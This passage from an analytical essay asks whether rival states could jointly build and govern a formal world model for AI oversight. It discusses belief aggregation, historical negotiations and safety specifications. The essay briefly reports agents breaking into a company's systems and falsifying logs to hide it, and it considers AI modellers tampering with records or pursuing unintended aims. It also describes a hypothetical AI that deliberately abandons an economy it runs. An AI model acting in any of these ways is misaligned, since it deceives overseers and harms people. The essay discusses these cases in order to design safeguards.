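Pooling also gives pessimists an advantage that a party could exploit. Suppose Y honestly puts a controller's risk between 2% and 2.5% but dislikes the controller because it favours X's exporters. Y can block it by adding one theory under which the risk is 3.1%, and X cannot undo this by adding ten optimistic theories. Y could also pick a theory under which only X's favourite policies are dangerous, and so influence the bargain without voting. A standard of evidence for admitting theories would limit this tactic,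 but the parties would then have to agree on who applies it.

Economists have studied less drastic ways to combine sets of beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) considers people who each hold a set of plausible distributions and judge one option at least as good as another only if it is at least as good under every distribution in their set. The paper builds on theorems by Danan and colleagues. If the group must follow every unanimous preference, and its members' tastes differ enough, then the group's set may include a distribution only if every member the group gives weight to finds it plausible. X and Y have no distributions in common, so the group would have to ignore one state's interests altogether. If the group must follow unanimous preferences only where tastes do not conflict, it may use any part of the pooled set.

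Kurata and Nakamura add the condition that, where tastes do not conflict, the group must not affirm that one option is at least as good as another if no member can affirm it. They prove that, whichever distribution is picked from each member's set, the group must then keep at least one weighted average of the distributions picked. In the blackout example, a single figure anywhere from 2% to 4% satisfies this. Where the members' sets overlap, the group must keep the whole overlap.

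X and Y could therefore defend a much smaller set than the full pool. But the controller would pass with a compromise figure of 2.5% and fail with one of 3.5%, and the theorem doesn't determine which figure to use. Y, which believes the risk is at least 4%, would probably insist on the full pool for anything it regards as a safety limit.

### Separate models and shifting priorities

The alternative is to leave each side's beliefs as they are. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) examine how one machine should act for several principals (the people, companies or states it serves) whose beliefs differ as well as their wishes. One example is two nations, allies or adversaries, deciding whether to deploy a very powerful AI system together. If shared control looks unattractive, they may rush to build competing systems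 and spend less time on safety.

The two papers prove essentially the same theorem. Each principal has its own model of the environment and its own utility function, which assigns a number to each possible history. The models need to share only the machine's possible actions, its possible observations and the number of time steps. The principals must also know one another's beliefs and still not want to change their own.

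The proof has three steps. Because the machine can choose between policies by lottery, the pairs of expected utilities that it can achieve form a convex shape. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises a weighted sum,

w₁ × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × E₂[U₂]

where U₁ is the first principal's utility, E₁ is the expectation under that principal's own model, and w₁ is its weight.

Critch and Russell then treat the sum as one imaginary decision problem. A hidden coin determines, at the start, either that the first principal's model is true and its utility is the one to maximise, or that both belong to the second. The weights are the probabilities of the two sides of the coin. Finally, a machine that solves this problem will learn about the coin from what it observes, by ordinary Bayesian updating. Its effective weights change accordingly:

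new weight of principal i ∝ wᵢ × Pᵢ(observations so far, given the actions taken)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and Pᵢ is the probability under principal i's model.

Suppose X and Y start with equal weights, and X's model gives a mild December a probability of 0.8 while Y's gives it 0.2. If December is mild, multiplying each party's weight by the probability its model gave that outcome yields 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for X and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for Y. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the controller now gives X's interests four times the weight of Y's. If X's model again gives the actual outcome four times the probability that Y's does, the ratio becomes 16 to 1.

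So the state that forecasts the weather better gains influence over decisions such as whose factories lose power first. Critch concedes that this is a little counterintuitive, but it follows from Pareto optimality. A policy that ignored the difference in beliefs would miss a trade that both states wanted when they chose the policy.

Critch and Russell illustrate such a trade with a cake. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. A robot that always splits the cake gives each of them 20. Based on their own beliefs, each expects a value of 27 from a robot that gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. A robot with fixed weights cannot match this. It always splits the cake if Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, and outside that range it gives the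 whole cake to the same person whatever the colour.

Small disagreements can have large effects over time. Suppose X expects a daily reading to be high on 55% of days and Y expects 45%. If 55% of the days in a year turn out high, X ends the year with over 99.9% of the weight. Y could have hedged by giving X's theory 10% credence in its own model. That model would then have assigned the year's readings at least a tenth of the probability that X's model did, and Y's weight could never have fallen below one eleventh. A state that might lose influence this way has a strong reason to take its rival's theory seriously.

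Evidence about rare disasters comes much more slowly. Suppose the yearly blackout risk is 1.5% under X and 5% under Y. After 20 winters without a blackout, X's weight would rise only from 0.5 to about 0.67. A blackout in the first winter would raise Y's weight from 0.5 to about 0.77, but only after the harm had happened.

The theorem also assumes that each principal has a single probability for each event, whereas OAA's models use credal sets. If X's set allowed probabilities from 0.6 to 0.9 for the mild December, and Y's allowed probabilities from 0.1 to 0.4, X's new weight could be anything from 0.6 to 0.9, and the parties would need another rule to choose a value.

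Separate models also don't help the controller that failed the pooled test. If each state checks the 3% limit against its own model and both checks must succeed, the controller still fails, because Y's model gives 6%. Separate models would help if each state's beliefs governed only its own interests. X's figures could determine whether a policy meets a limit on blackouts in X's territory, and Y could not block the policy by being pessimistic about those blackouts. But the states cannot divide up a harm that would affect them both, such as an engineered pandemic.

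### Why a state might refuse the bet

Critch describes this kind of machine as a device for settling bets between its principals. The winner gets more priority in the machine's later decisions, and each principal accepts the bet because it expects to win.

A government may not want to gamble at all with electricity for its hospitals or water for its farms. If it loses, its people's needs count for less, even though those needs have not changed. Ministers would also find it hard to explain at home that the country had lost priority because its meteorologists' forecast for December was wrong.

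Even a government that accepts the bet may regret it. Both sides expect to gain before the observation, but afterwards the loser is bound to a system that mainly serves its rival, and it would do better to leave. Critch and Russell suggest that explicit bets could make contracts more attractive, provided the parties still uphold the contract once the bets are settled. OAA's time limits could lower the stakes if the weights returned to their starting values at each renewal, since each bet would then cover only one short deployment.

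States can also influence the outcomes they bet on. A state that predicted few border incidents could order its patrols to stay away, and gain weight when the prediction came true. Critch and Russell acknowledge that principals usually keep living in the environment where their machine acts, but leave this complication to later work.

Critch lists more open problems. The requirement that the principals know each other's beliefs is unrealistic if one has made observations the other has not. Alice would then want to learn from Bob's beliefs, and might give up some of her weight in return for his data. A principal may also gain by misreporting its beliefs or exaggerating how well it would do without an agreement. Secrecy makes these problems worse between rival states, since the data that would settle a dispute may concern weapons or weaknesses in the power grid.

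### Agreement for opposite reasons

A deeper objection from philosophers and economists is that the parties' agreement to such bets may give no good reason to go ahead with them. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin calls unanimity spurious when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons.

Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. One group in the poor country wants the bridge because it expects an influx of goods and techniques to replace a way of life it considers backward. The rest want it because they expect little traffic, which would bring a few conveniences and leave their way of life intact. Everyone votes for the bridge, although the two groups want opposite futures and at least one has misjudged what will happen. Mongin argues that an international organisation should not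 treat this vote as a reason to build it.

Wars can start from the same kind of agreement. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* illustrates his idea with two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. Qu recounts a similar example from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, in which two people agree to a duel because each expects to gain at the other's expense.

The cake bet has this structure too. Alice and Bob together expect 54 units of value from the bet, but they will receive 30 whatever the colour, while an even split would give them 40. Their expectations cannot both be accurate, and the apparent gain comes entirely from the conflict between them.

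Mongin links this to a theorem about groups. Suppose that each member has probabilities and utilities and maximises expected utility, and that the group must do the same. If the group must also respect every unanimous preference, then under fairly mild conditions the only solutions are forms of dictatorship, in which the group copies one member's probabilities or utilities. A stronger version of the unanimity rule leaves no solution. Critch and Russell avoid this result because their machine ties each party's values to that party's beliefs, rather than keeping one set of beliefs separate from one set of values.

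*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) avoids this problem by weakening the unanimity rule, so that the group must follow a unanimous preference only when the members also agree on the relevant probabilities. The group's probabilities and utilities are then each weighted combinations of the members'.

For the blackout, this means replacing the two ranges with one average. The midpoints are 1.5% for X and 5% for Y, and equal weights give 3.25%, so the controller fails. If X's beliefs had 60% of the weight, the average would be 2.9% and the controller would pass. The parties would be bargaining over how much weight each side's science gets, and the average would no longer protect Y if Y is right.

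Averaging can also go wrong when the parties have private information. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, from which two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back. Neither sees the other's ball. Each then estimates the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). If 10% of the balls are white, a person who has drawn a white one will say 10%, because the total is even only if the other person also drew white. If both say 10%, the average is 10%, but an observer who knows the set-up can infer that both drew white and that the total is therefore certainly even.

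*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the same difficulty for the restricted rule of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler. The rule can force the group to follow a shared preference that every member would drop if they pooled what they knew. Two intelligence services that report only their conclusions to a common model would run this risk. In Mongin's example, the error disappears once the two people hear each other's answers, because each can then infer what the other drew. The parties should therefore share evidence before they apply any formula for combining beliefs.

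People can reach a spurious consensus even when their beliefs are identical. In Kurata and Nakamura's example, a reform would give one politician 30 and the other −70. Which of two events occurs determines who gains, but together they lose 40 either way. The status quo gives both zero. Both politicians think that each event has a probability between 20% and 80%. Neither will affirm that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because each would expect to gain from the reform at some probabilities in that range.

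OAA's worst-case rule would avoid that mistake, since each politician's worst expectation from the reform is −50. But the rule can also reject a good policy. If the payoffs were 70 and −30, each politician's worst expectation would be −10 and both would refuse, although together they would gain 40 in either event. If they agreed beforehand that the winner would pay the loser 50, each would receive 20 for certain and both would accept. This conditional payment is insurance, and states would be mistaken to rule it out along with bets.

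*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a test that separates the two. Every party must prefer the change, and there must also be at least one belief under which every party would gain if they all held it. The insured reform passes under any belief. The cake bet fails because Alice gains over an even split only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third.

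For rival states, the most defensible arrangement seems to be to pool their theories when checking limits on shared harms, let each state value the remaining policies by its own model, and refuse any bargain that fails the no-betting test. This would rule out some deals that both sides initially want, and by Critch and Russell's argument, a less attractive bargain makes a race more likely. But if both states like a deal only because each expects the other to lose, it is also the kind of deal the loser is most likely to abandon.

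### A network of competing models

The Gaia Network, a proposal presented in December 2023, would pursue OAA's goals without a single world model. Its designers compared it to the Web, with models in place of pages. Each model would cover a particular target, such as one farm, or a general class, such as all farms. Many groups would host models of what they know best. Several models of the same target could compete, and users would choose whichever predicted best for them.

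The network also combines the modelling, planning and acting that OAA keeps separate. A Gaia agent observes its target, updates its model and recommends or takes actions in a continuous loop, so each model is tested against reality with little delay. The models use approximate Bayesian inference and could adopt credal sets when suitable software exists. Agents would score one another's contributions by free energy, which roughly measures how badly a model fits the data, plus a penalty for complexity. They could use these scores to price knowledge.

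The company Digital Gaia built a demonstration in the first half of 2023. Each node modelled one piece of land, combined reports from farming projects with satellite data, predicted the land's condition and, where its model allowed, recommended improvements. The partners included Savimbo, a conservation organisation that manages community projects in Colombia. At the time of the proposal, the company lacked the funds to turn the system into a product.

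This design suits states that refuse to let a common editor decide what goes into their scientific models. X and Y could each run a model of the grid and publish its forecasts, so both would build a public track record. As under Critch and Russell's theorem, accurate forecasters gain influence, but here they mainly influence what others believe. The less accurate party can accept that more easily than having its interests given lower priority.

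The record would be least informative about the most serious dangers. A model that leaves out a rare catastrophe can predict ordinary days as well as one that includes it, so 20 winters without a catastrophe would do little to show whether X's theory or Y's is right. The designers argue that useful knowledge will attract contributors, who will find it worthwhile to filter out bad models, but they call this argument heuristic and say they are still seeking direct evidence. Filtering would be harder against a hostile state with a large budget than in a farming project.

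Competition between models doesn't produce a safety guarantee either. A proof that blackout risk stays below 3% has to refer to a specific model or set of models. If X and Y ran rival models on such a network and still wanted that proof, they would first have to agree on which models it must cover, so they would again have to decide whose theories belong in the pool.

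## Could hostile states write one model together?

In the grid example, the engineers of X and Y exchanged their data and argued in good faith. Hostile states would keep some data secret, suspect each other's contributions, and worry that the finished model would help the other side in a war. Dalrymple says little about this in his documents, but he gives two reasons to think many countries could build such a model together. The countries could divide the work, and everyone could inspect the tools.

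In the governance note that Kolly and Segerie reproduce, Dalrymple cites the Apollo programme and the International Space Station as examples of divided work. Apollo is a weak example here because one government ran and paid for it. The Station is a better one, since the United States and Russia built it with other partners and kept operating it after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But China was never a partner. Since 2011, US law has barred NASA from bilateral projects with China without special clearance, and China has built its own station.

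A space station is also easier to divide than a world model. Its modules connect at hatches, and each partner can keep much of what is inside its own module private. In a world model, an assumption about the weather affects the electricity module, which affects the hospital module, so each party has to care about the assumptions inside the others' modules.

ARIA's 2024 call for sociotechnical research, issued under Dalrymple, requires any software from the projects to be open source. A state that feared a back door in its rival's software could then read the code and compile its own copy. The call also describes the programme's modelling tools as the eventual platform for a "global assurance mechanism", through which several actors could verify that AI systems comply with internationally agreed norms.

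Open code helps only those who can understand it. In 2023, Kolly and Segerie reported Kosoy's claim that only three people in the world fully understood her infra-Bayesian theory, and they called this a significant obstacle to a large international project. Good software could let most contributors work without understanding the mathematics, but each rival state would still want a few people of its own who could check the mathematics.

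No rivals have tried to write an OAA world model together, so the best evidence comes from older disputes in which governments needed to agree on a scientific or economic model. Dalrymple's note mentions none of the four cases below, and the comparison with OAA is an inference.

### The price of seabed metals

In the 1970s, more than 150 countries were negotiating a law of the sea. They could not agree on what companies should pay for mining nodules, lumps of metal oxide on the deep ocean floor that can be rich in nickel, copper and cobalt. Developing countries expected large profits and wanted high payments, while industrialised countries feared low profits and wanted low payments. They could not simply trade concessions, because their assumptions about an industry that did not yet exist differed.

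The model that helped them grew out of an experimental course and a graduate thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Lance Antrim, a member of the team, tells its history in a chapter of the conference volume *Coastal Zone and Continental Shelf Conflict Resolution* (Nyhart, 1985). The team divided a hypothetical project into exploration, mining, shipping and processing, and estimated the costs from similar equipment in other industries. They calculated the project's rate of return with and without payments to an international seabed authority. They first did this by hand, which took more than a day. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration later paid for a computer version and had industry experts criticise it.

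Developing countries had reason to distrust a model with American funding. A group of church organisations therefore hosted a Saturday workshop away from United Nations premises, so that nobody would appear to have accepted the model in advance. Delegates questioned the team at length and European mining representatives criticised the model, an exchange that helped persuade developing countries that it would not be biased against them. The Norwegian ambassador, whom developing countries respected, then heard the team's analysis of his own proposal and said he would revise it accordingly.

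T. T. B. Koh of Singapore chaired the negotiating group on payments. His staff had scores of possible compromises tested on an Apple II version of the model. Members of the MIT team who had joined the US delegation maintained it, but the delegation agreed that only Koh's group would receive the results. In the least profitable of the six final test cases, Koh's scheme cut the rate of return from 7.9% to 6.1% and raised $258m for the authority. In the most profitable, it cut the return from 26.6% to 23.9% and raised $1,964m. Less profitable projects would therefore pay little, which had been the industrialised countries' main concern, and highly profitable ones would pay the large sums that developing countries wanted.

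James Sebenius, an economist who worked on these negotiations for the US government, examined four cases of this kind. *The computer as mediator* (Sebenius 1982) points out that a model can let negotiators leave an entrenched position because a calculation has convinced them, without conceding anything to an opponent. Rival governments bargaining over AI would need this too, since neither could easily tell its public that it had given in to the other.

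But Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the seabed committee, complained in 1978 that delegates were adopting models based on "fictitious data" and had become "mere spectators" at a contest between experts. The mining model described one kind of business. A world model for OAA would cover far more subjects, so most ministers would understand even less of it than the delegates understood of the mining model.

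Delegates also had no time to review every change to the program, and Antrim writes that they relied on the team's integrity. Hostile states could not rely on a team that one of them employed, so in OAA the record of patches and the small proof-checking program would have to replace much of the personal trust that delegates placed in the team in the 1970s.

Koh's payment terms survived the rest of the conference, and they were not among the objections to the treaty that the United States later spent a year listing. Yet the main industrialised countries refused to support the seabed regime in 1982. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) explain this by those countries' preferences over decision-making rules, which the mining model did not cover. A further agreement in 1994 set aside the detailed payment terms too, before anyone had mined nodules commercially. So the model settled the dispute it was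 designed to analyse, but the agreement failed over who would have the votes. OAA could fail in the same way if the parties accept its world model but disagree over their bargaining weights.

### Acid rain across the Iron Curtain

The MIT team wrote its mining model first, and the negotiators adopted it later. In another chapter of the same volume, Nyhart and Dauer compare this with having the parties build a model together. Adopting an existing model is efficient, but it can lock in facts and interests that are still changing. When the parties build a model together, they argue about its data and assumptions and try to reach consensus on them. Nyhart and Dauer present the comparison as theory and don't claim to have proved it. Under OAA, the parties would build the model together, and a European model of acid rain came closer to that than the mining model did.

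Sulphur dioxide from power stations crosses borders before it falls as acid. In 1985, governments agreed on a first reduction without an integrated model, according to *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe*. Every signatory had to make the same 30% cut. A flat rate is simple, but it doesn't account for what each cut costs or where the acid lands. Suppose one country can remove a tonne for $200 and another for $1,000, and both tonnes would fall on the same lake. Removing two tonnes in the first country costs $400, while removing one in each costs $1,200.

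Eastern and Western countries together founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna in 1972. IIASA later built a model of acid rain called RAINS, which linked the production of pollution to its movement through the air and its effects on the environment. *Acid Rain*, a history of the project, explains that a policymaker could choose a country's energy use and pollution controls and see the predicted consequences. Institutes in Poland and the Netherlands worked on the model with IIASA in the 1980s, when the two countries belonged to opposing alliances.

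Governments disagreed about how much each should cut. For the 1994 Oslo protocol on sulphur, IIASA used RAINS to search for the cheapest set of national cuts that would meet a common target of closing 60% of the gap between the acid falling on an area and the amount its ecosystems could tolerate. This moved the talks from one percentage cut for every country to a different emissions ceiling for each.

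IIASA's *The RAINS Model* calls RAINS the first computer model at the centre of negotiations for a major environmental agreement. According to IIASA's *From RAINS to GAINS and international legislation*, many technical participants trusted the model's non-partisan origins and believed that every party had open access to the same information. IIASA is praising its own product, but the protocol set separate national ceilings, which supports the claim that the model mattered.

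The results were not binding. Several governments promised smaller or later cuts than the cheapest solution required, and Britain accepted an 80% reduction only for 2010. The project had advantages that a model for governing AI would lack. Governments could share figures on coal and soil without revealing much of military value, and they had about ten years between the start of the work and the protocol.

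### Two nuclear explosions in 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union once had to correct a model together on a subject where both kept secrets. A treaty that they signed in 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither ratified it until 1990. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from distant seismic recordings, using a formula of this form:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

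The constants depend on the rock. *Identifying attacks in the Russia–Ukraine conflict using seismic array data* notes that such relationships are well established for specific test sites. American scientists knew the yields of tests in Nevada, but seismic waves travel more efficiently from the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so an explosion of the same size registers more strongly when it is set off there. The dispute was over how much to correct for this difference. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought a proper correction brought the tests within the limit.

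Using the wrong value for the constant a could make a country that had kept the treaty appear to have exceeded its limit by a factor of about three. If b is 0.75 and the Soviet site adds 0.35 to the magnitude, for example, someone who applies the Nevada formula to a legal test of 150 kilotons will estimate its yield at about 440 kilotons.

The two governments dealt with this through the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet specialists measured an explosion in Nevada in August 1988, and American specialists measured one in Kazakhstan in September. In one method, the shock wave crushed a cable buried near the nuclear device, and how fast it did so indicated the yield without any assumption about how well distant rock carries seismic waves. Seismologists could then compare this yield with their own estimates.

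The experiment helped the governments agree on new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. The rules included safeguards to stop the measuring equipment from picking up weapon design secrets. Both sides could make the agreed measurement, which gave them the number they lacked without requiring either to share its designs or trust the other's figures.

No experiment could supply many of the disputed numbers in OAA's model so safely. States can test how an electrical transformer behaves in a heatwave, but not how often an AI system's mistake would start a war. The experiment also came 14 years after the treaty, when relations were improving, so it is better evidence of what rivals can do once they want an agreement than of how to make them want one. It did not end the argument over method, as American officials still preferred the cable and Soviet officials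 preferred seismology.

### The baseline for the Nile

Egypt, Ethiopia and Sudan failed at an earlier stage, before they had a joint result to dispute. Ethiopia began building a large dam on the Blue Nile in 2011. Egypt depends on the Nile for almost all its fresh water and feared shortages, especially if Ethiopia filled the reservoir during a drought. In 2013, a panel with experts from the three countries and elsewhere recommended two more studies, one to simulate the river and the dam and another to assess the environmental, social and economic effects downstream. In March 2015, the three governments agreed to use the results in setting rules for filling and operating the dam.

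The governments hired outside consultants to build the models. The Dutch institute Deltares withdrew in 2015, and two French firms, BRL and Artelia, signed contracts in 2016. In 2017 the talks stalled over the consultants' first report, which only described how they would carry out the studies.

A central dispute was over the baseline, the conditions that the consultants would compare with those after the dam was built. Egypt wanted the baseline to reflect a 1959 treaty with Sudan that gave Egypt 55.5 billion cubic metres of water a year. Ethiopia had not signed that treaty and refused to let a technical study treat its allocation as the normal state of the river.

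If 53 billion cubic metres reach Egypt in a dry year, Egypt has lost 2.5 billion relative to the treaty, but gained 2.5 billion relative to a baseline that reserves 5 billion of its share for Ethiopia. Hydrologists from both countries could therefore agree on every flow in the river and still report opposite effects. Sebenius warned that models may prove irrelevant where negotiators' basic values clash, and here they clashed over the baseline, which had sounded purely technical.

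The joint studies never led to agreed rules. Ethiopia began filling the reservoir in 2020 and inaugurated the dam in 2025 without a binding agreement on how to operate it. The delay hurt Ethiopia less than the other side, because Ethiopia could keep building while the consultants waited for instructions.

OAA partly solves the baseline problem, because the world model would predict only the flows and each state would define its own losses in its demands. But any limit on the harm that an AI system adds to existing risks would still need a baseline. OAA does not solve the problem of delay. If two states are developing AI while they negotiate a model, the state that is ahead may prefer a long technical argument to an early agreement.

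### What would make an AI-relevant model harder

Secrecy, sabotage and the race to develop AI would cause more trouble for OAA than they did in these cases. Each problem has plausible responses, but most of them make the model less useful or more expensive.

**The model would reveal weaknesses.** A model that can predict blackouts must represent how a grid fails. A military planner could also use the results of OAA's search for bad cases as a list of targets.

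A state could reply by contributing only a coarse module. Suppose Y has 40 substations and a shared controller decides which one to take out of service for repair. For 39 of them, switching one off carries a 0.5% risk of a major blackout, but for the other the risk is 4%. To hide which substation is the riskiest, Y could write a module that gives only an upper bound of 4% for every substation. The bound is correct, but under a 3% limit the checker would forbid every repair.

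Y could do better with decoys. It could forbid the controller to touch five substations, including the critical one, and truthfully state that the risk for the other 35 is at most 0.5%. The controller could then repair those 35, and X would learn only that at least one of the five might matter. Y would have to maintain the five itself and be careful with later updates, because changing the list after a new power station opened could reveal which substation it had been protecting.

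**States would withhold military data.** An AI system that manages ports, satellites or air traffic could affect forces that neither side will describe. A state might give bounds instead, for example by declaring that interruptions to a satellite link are harmless up to two minutes and may be dangerous beyond that. Similarly, the 1990 rules on nuclear tests let inspectors measure the yield but restricted what else their equipment could record.

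The other state would still have to decide whether to believe the bound. In some negotiations, Nyhart and Dauer used a neutral scientific adviser who consulted each side's scientists in confidence and then told everyone what was known, unknown or in dispute. They applied the method to companies that shared liability for toxic substances. Two nuclear powers would find it much harder to choose somebody they both trusted with military secrets. Cryptography might let a state prove that hidden data satisfy a bound, but it could not show that the data were true.

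**A patch could hide a favourable assumption.** X might submit a detailed and mostly accurate model of the gas network that understates how often one pipeline fails. A policy that depends on that pipeline would then pass the safety check. The false number would be small, well documented and surrounded by hundreds of correct ones.

Adding possibilities to a credal set can never help a policy pass, so reviewers should look hardest at patches that remove possibilities or narrow a range. The parties could start with wide ranges and require evidence and every rival's approval before anyone narrows them.

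Rival reviewers should also be more motivated than friendly ones. The mining model gained credibility because critics had attacked it in front of the people who would use it. But motivated reviewers can still miss flaws. If X and Z planted 100 flaws between them, and two independent teams each had a 70% chance of finding any one of them, both teams would miss about nine, and an attacker might need only one. A third team of the same quality would reduce the expected number to about three.

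**One side's AI might do the modelling.** The state with the best AI systems would also have the best AI modellers. Its rival would have to consider that these systems might favour their owner because of their instructions or training. The systems might also have aims that neither state intended.

States could not rely on OAA's approval records if the AI systems could tamper with them. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise in July 2026 and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Each state would therefore need its own copy of the records on computers that no AI modeller could alter.

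The best reply is for each state to model the same system independently, with its own experts and its own AI, and then compare the results. This resembles the 1988 experiment, in which each side took its own measurements. Neither state has to trust the other's modeller where the two models agree, and people know to examine the parts where they differ. This approach roughly doubles the work of modelling, and it is less effective if both AI systems learned the same mistake from the same scientific papers. It also does little for smaller states without advanced AI, which would have to choose which power's modeller to trust.

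The work could speed up AI development, because a detailed simulator of the world is a good place to train AI systems. Anyone who obtained the simulator could discard the safety requirements and train a policy for some other purpose. An open model would let anyone do this, including groups outside the agreement.

The states could publish the modelling tools and keep the model private. That would protect it from outsiders unless someone stole it, but the rival states, which may be the ones racing to develop AI, would still have access. The states could host the most detailed parts on jointly controlled computers that ran only approved training. They could also begin with narrow subjects, since a simulator of one river basin would add little to an AI system's general abilities. The cost of training in a very large simulator might keep out smaller groups but would hardly stop a major power.

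A more basic problem is that the parties might need dangerous AI systems to write the model at all. Kolly and Segerie thought OAA required modellers more capable than a system that could publish papers at a leading machine-learning conference. They saw that ability as the threshold for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at increasing speed. They concluded that the plan required robust global coordination before the modelling was complete. If they are right, the shared model could not first bring the rivals together, because they would already need some agreement to control the AI race while they wrote it.

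### Where the US–China talks stand

The United States and China are the rivals that matter most for such a project, and their official talks on AI are at an early stage. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026, the two governments held their first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

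Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements. They are almost identical, except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council calls it AI. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but did not adopt it.

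The different names may do no harm in a diplomatic announcement, but anyone writing a formal model would have to define which systems the term covers before software could check any statement about them.

The incident channel already needs some definitions of this kind. The governments had not made clear which incidents would justify using it or what information each would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggested unauthorised access by an autonomous agent as a likely trigger, and thought that whether the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

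Experts VOA interviewed did not expect the talks to cover technological cooperation or comprehensive AI governance. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. In his view, China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China had established an AI dialogue and expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced AI models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (11 November 2026). The governments had scheduled another round for November, but these reports don't confirm that it took place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold political dialogue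 as Xi set to host Trump* (2026).

None of these announcements or reports mentions a proposal for a shared world model. The exchange on testing comes closest, although it concerns AI systems rather than models of the world in which they act. It could still lead to a small trial of joint modelling. Each country could test the same publicly available AI system on its own computers, predict how often the system would break a stated rule in a simulated power grid, and compare its predictions with the other's. The countries would learn how much their methods' predictions differ without having to disclose details of a real grid or a secret AI system.

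## How would each side's demands become formal specifications?

Two countries can compare predictions of how often an AI system will break a rule only after someone has written the rule in terms that software can check. In OAA, this starts with desiderata, which Kolly and Segerie describe as sorting the world model's histories into desirable and undesirable ones.

A desideratum applies to a whole history, so it can express demands that can't be checked at any single moment. Suppose Y lets X take extra water from a shared reservoir in spring, and X promises to return it by August. Nobody can tell from the water level in June whether X kept its promise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that the usual rewards in reinforcement learning, which depend only on the current step, cannot express preferences that extend over time.

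A specification limits the probability of violating a desideratum, as the 3% limit on blackouts does. Dalrymple also wants conditional specifications, in which one event must follow another with a probability in a stated range. For example, if a storm cuts the line to a hospital, power must return within ten minutes with a probability of at least 99.9%.

### Harm compared with doing nothing

The 2024 thesis gives one worked example of a safety specification. In simplified notation, it reads:

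P(some person v in V comes to harm under AIController but not under DoNothing) < 10⁻⁴

The probability covers everything the model leaves uncertain, such as the weather and equipment faults. For each way of settling those unknowns, the model produces two histories with the same storms and faults, one with the AI controller in charge and one in which it does nothing. V is the set of people whose harm counts. The condition holds if, in fewer than one case in 10,000, someone in V is harmed only in the history with the AI.

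Under this comparison, the AI is not responsible for ordinary misfortune. If a storm kills somebody in both histories, the death does not count against the AI. Developers therefore have to prove only that the AI is very unlikely to harm anyone who would otherwise have been unharmed, not that the world will be safe.

The comparison also stops a controller from offsetting the deaths it causes with the lives it saves. Suppose that in 10,000 equally likely winters, blackouts kill people in 300 winters without the AI and in 100 with it. In 40 of those 100, the dead include somebody who would have survived without the AI. The controller cuts the number of deadly winters by two thirds, but it still fails, because 40 in 10,000 is 40 times the limit. A government might gladly accept such a controller. Dalrymple offers the formula only as an example, and the parties could choose a limit on total deaths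 instead.

The number 10⁻⁴ means little until the parties fix the period it covers. If it applies to a one-week deployment that they renew every week, the risk could reach about 0.5% over a year and 10% over 20 years. The formula also treats one death and a million deaths alike, since it depends only on whether at least one person comes to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a better tool, the societal risk curve, which sets a tolerated yearly frequency for accidents of each size.

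The parties must also decide who belongs in V. If X and Y include only their own citizens, the checker could approve a policy that ruins a third country downstream. Dalrymple sees a substantial risk that a method for making AI systems obey arbitrary specifications will be used with specifications that some affected people had no part in writing.

"Do nothing" is hard to define. If it means the controller sends no orders to any power station, the grid soon collapses in every comparison history. Almost everyone who depends on it may then be harmed anyway, so a very bad controller could pass the test. If it means the old controller stays in charge, the test is much stricter, but it protects whatever the old controller did. Suppose the old controller always cut power in Y's cities before X's. A fairer controller would sometimes cut power in X's cities first, and anyone it harmed there would count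 as a new victim. X therefore has a reason to insist on this baseline, much as Egypt insisted on its treaty share of the Nile.

The date of the comparison matters too. A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) imagines an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining it. The deaths that follow count as harm if the baseline is a world where nobody ever deployed the AI. But if the parties reset the baseline at each renewal, the new baseline is the AI doing nothing from the last renewal onward. That is the same withdrawal that kills people, so the formula doesn't count their deaths as harm.

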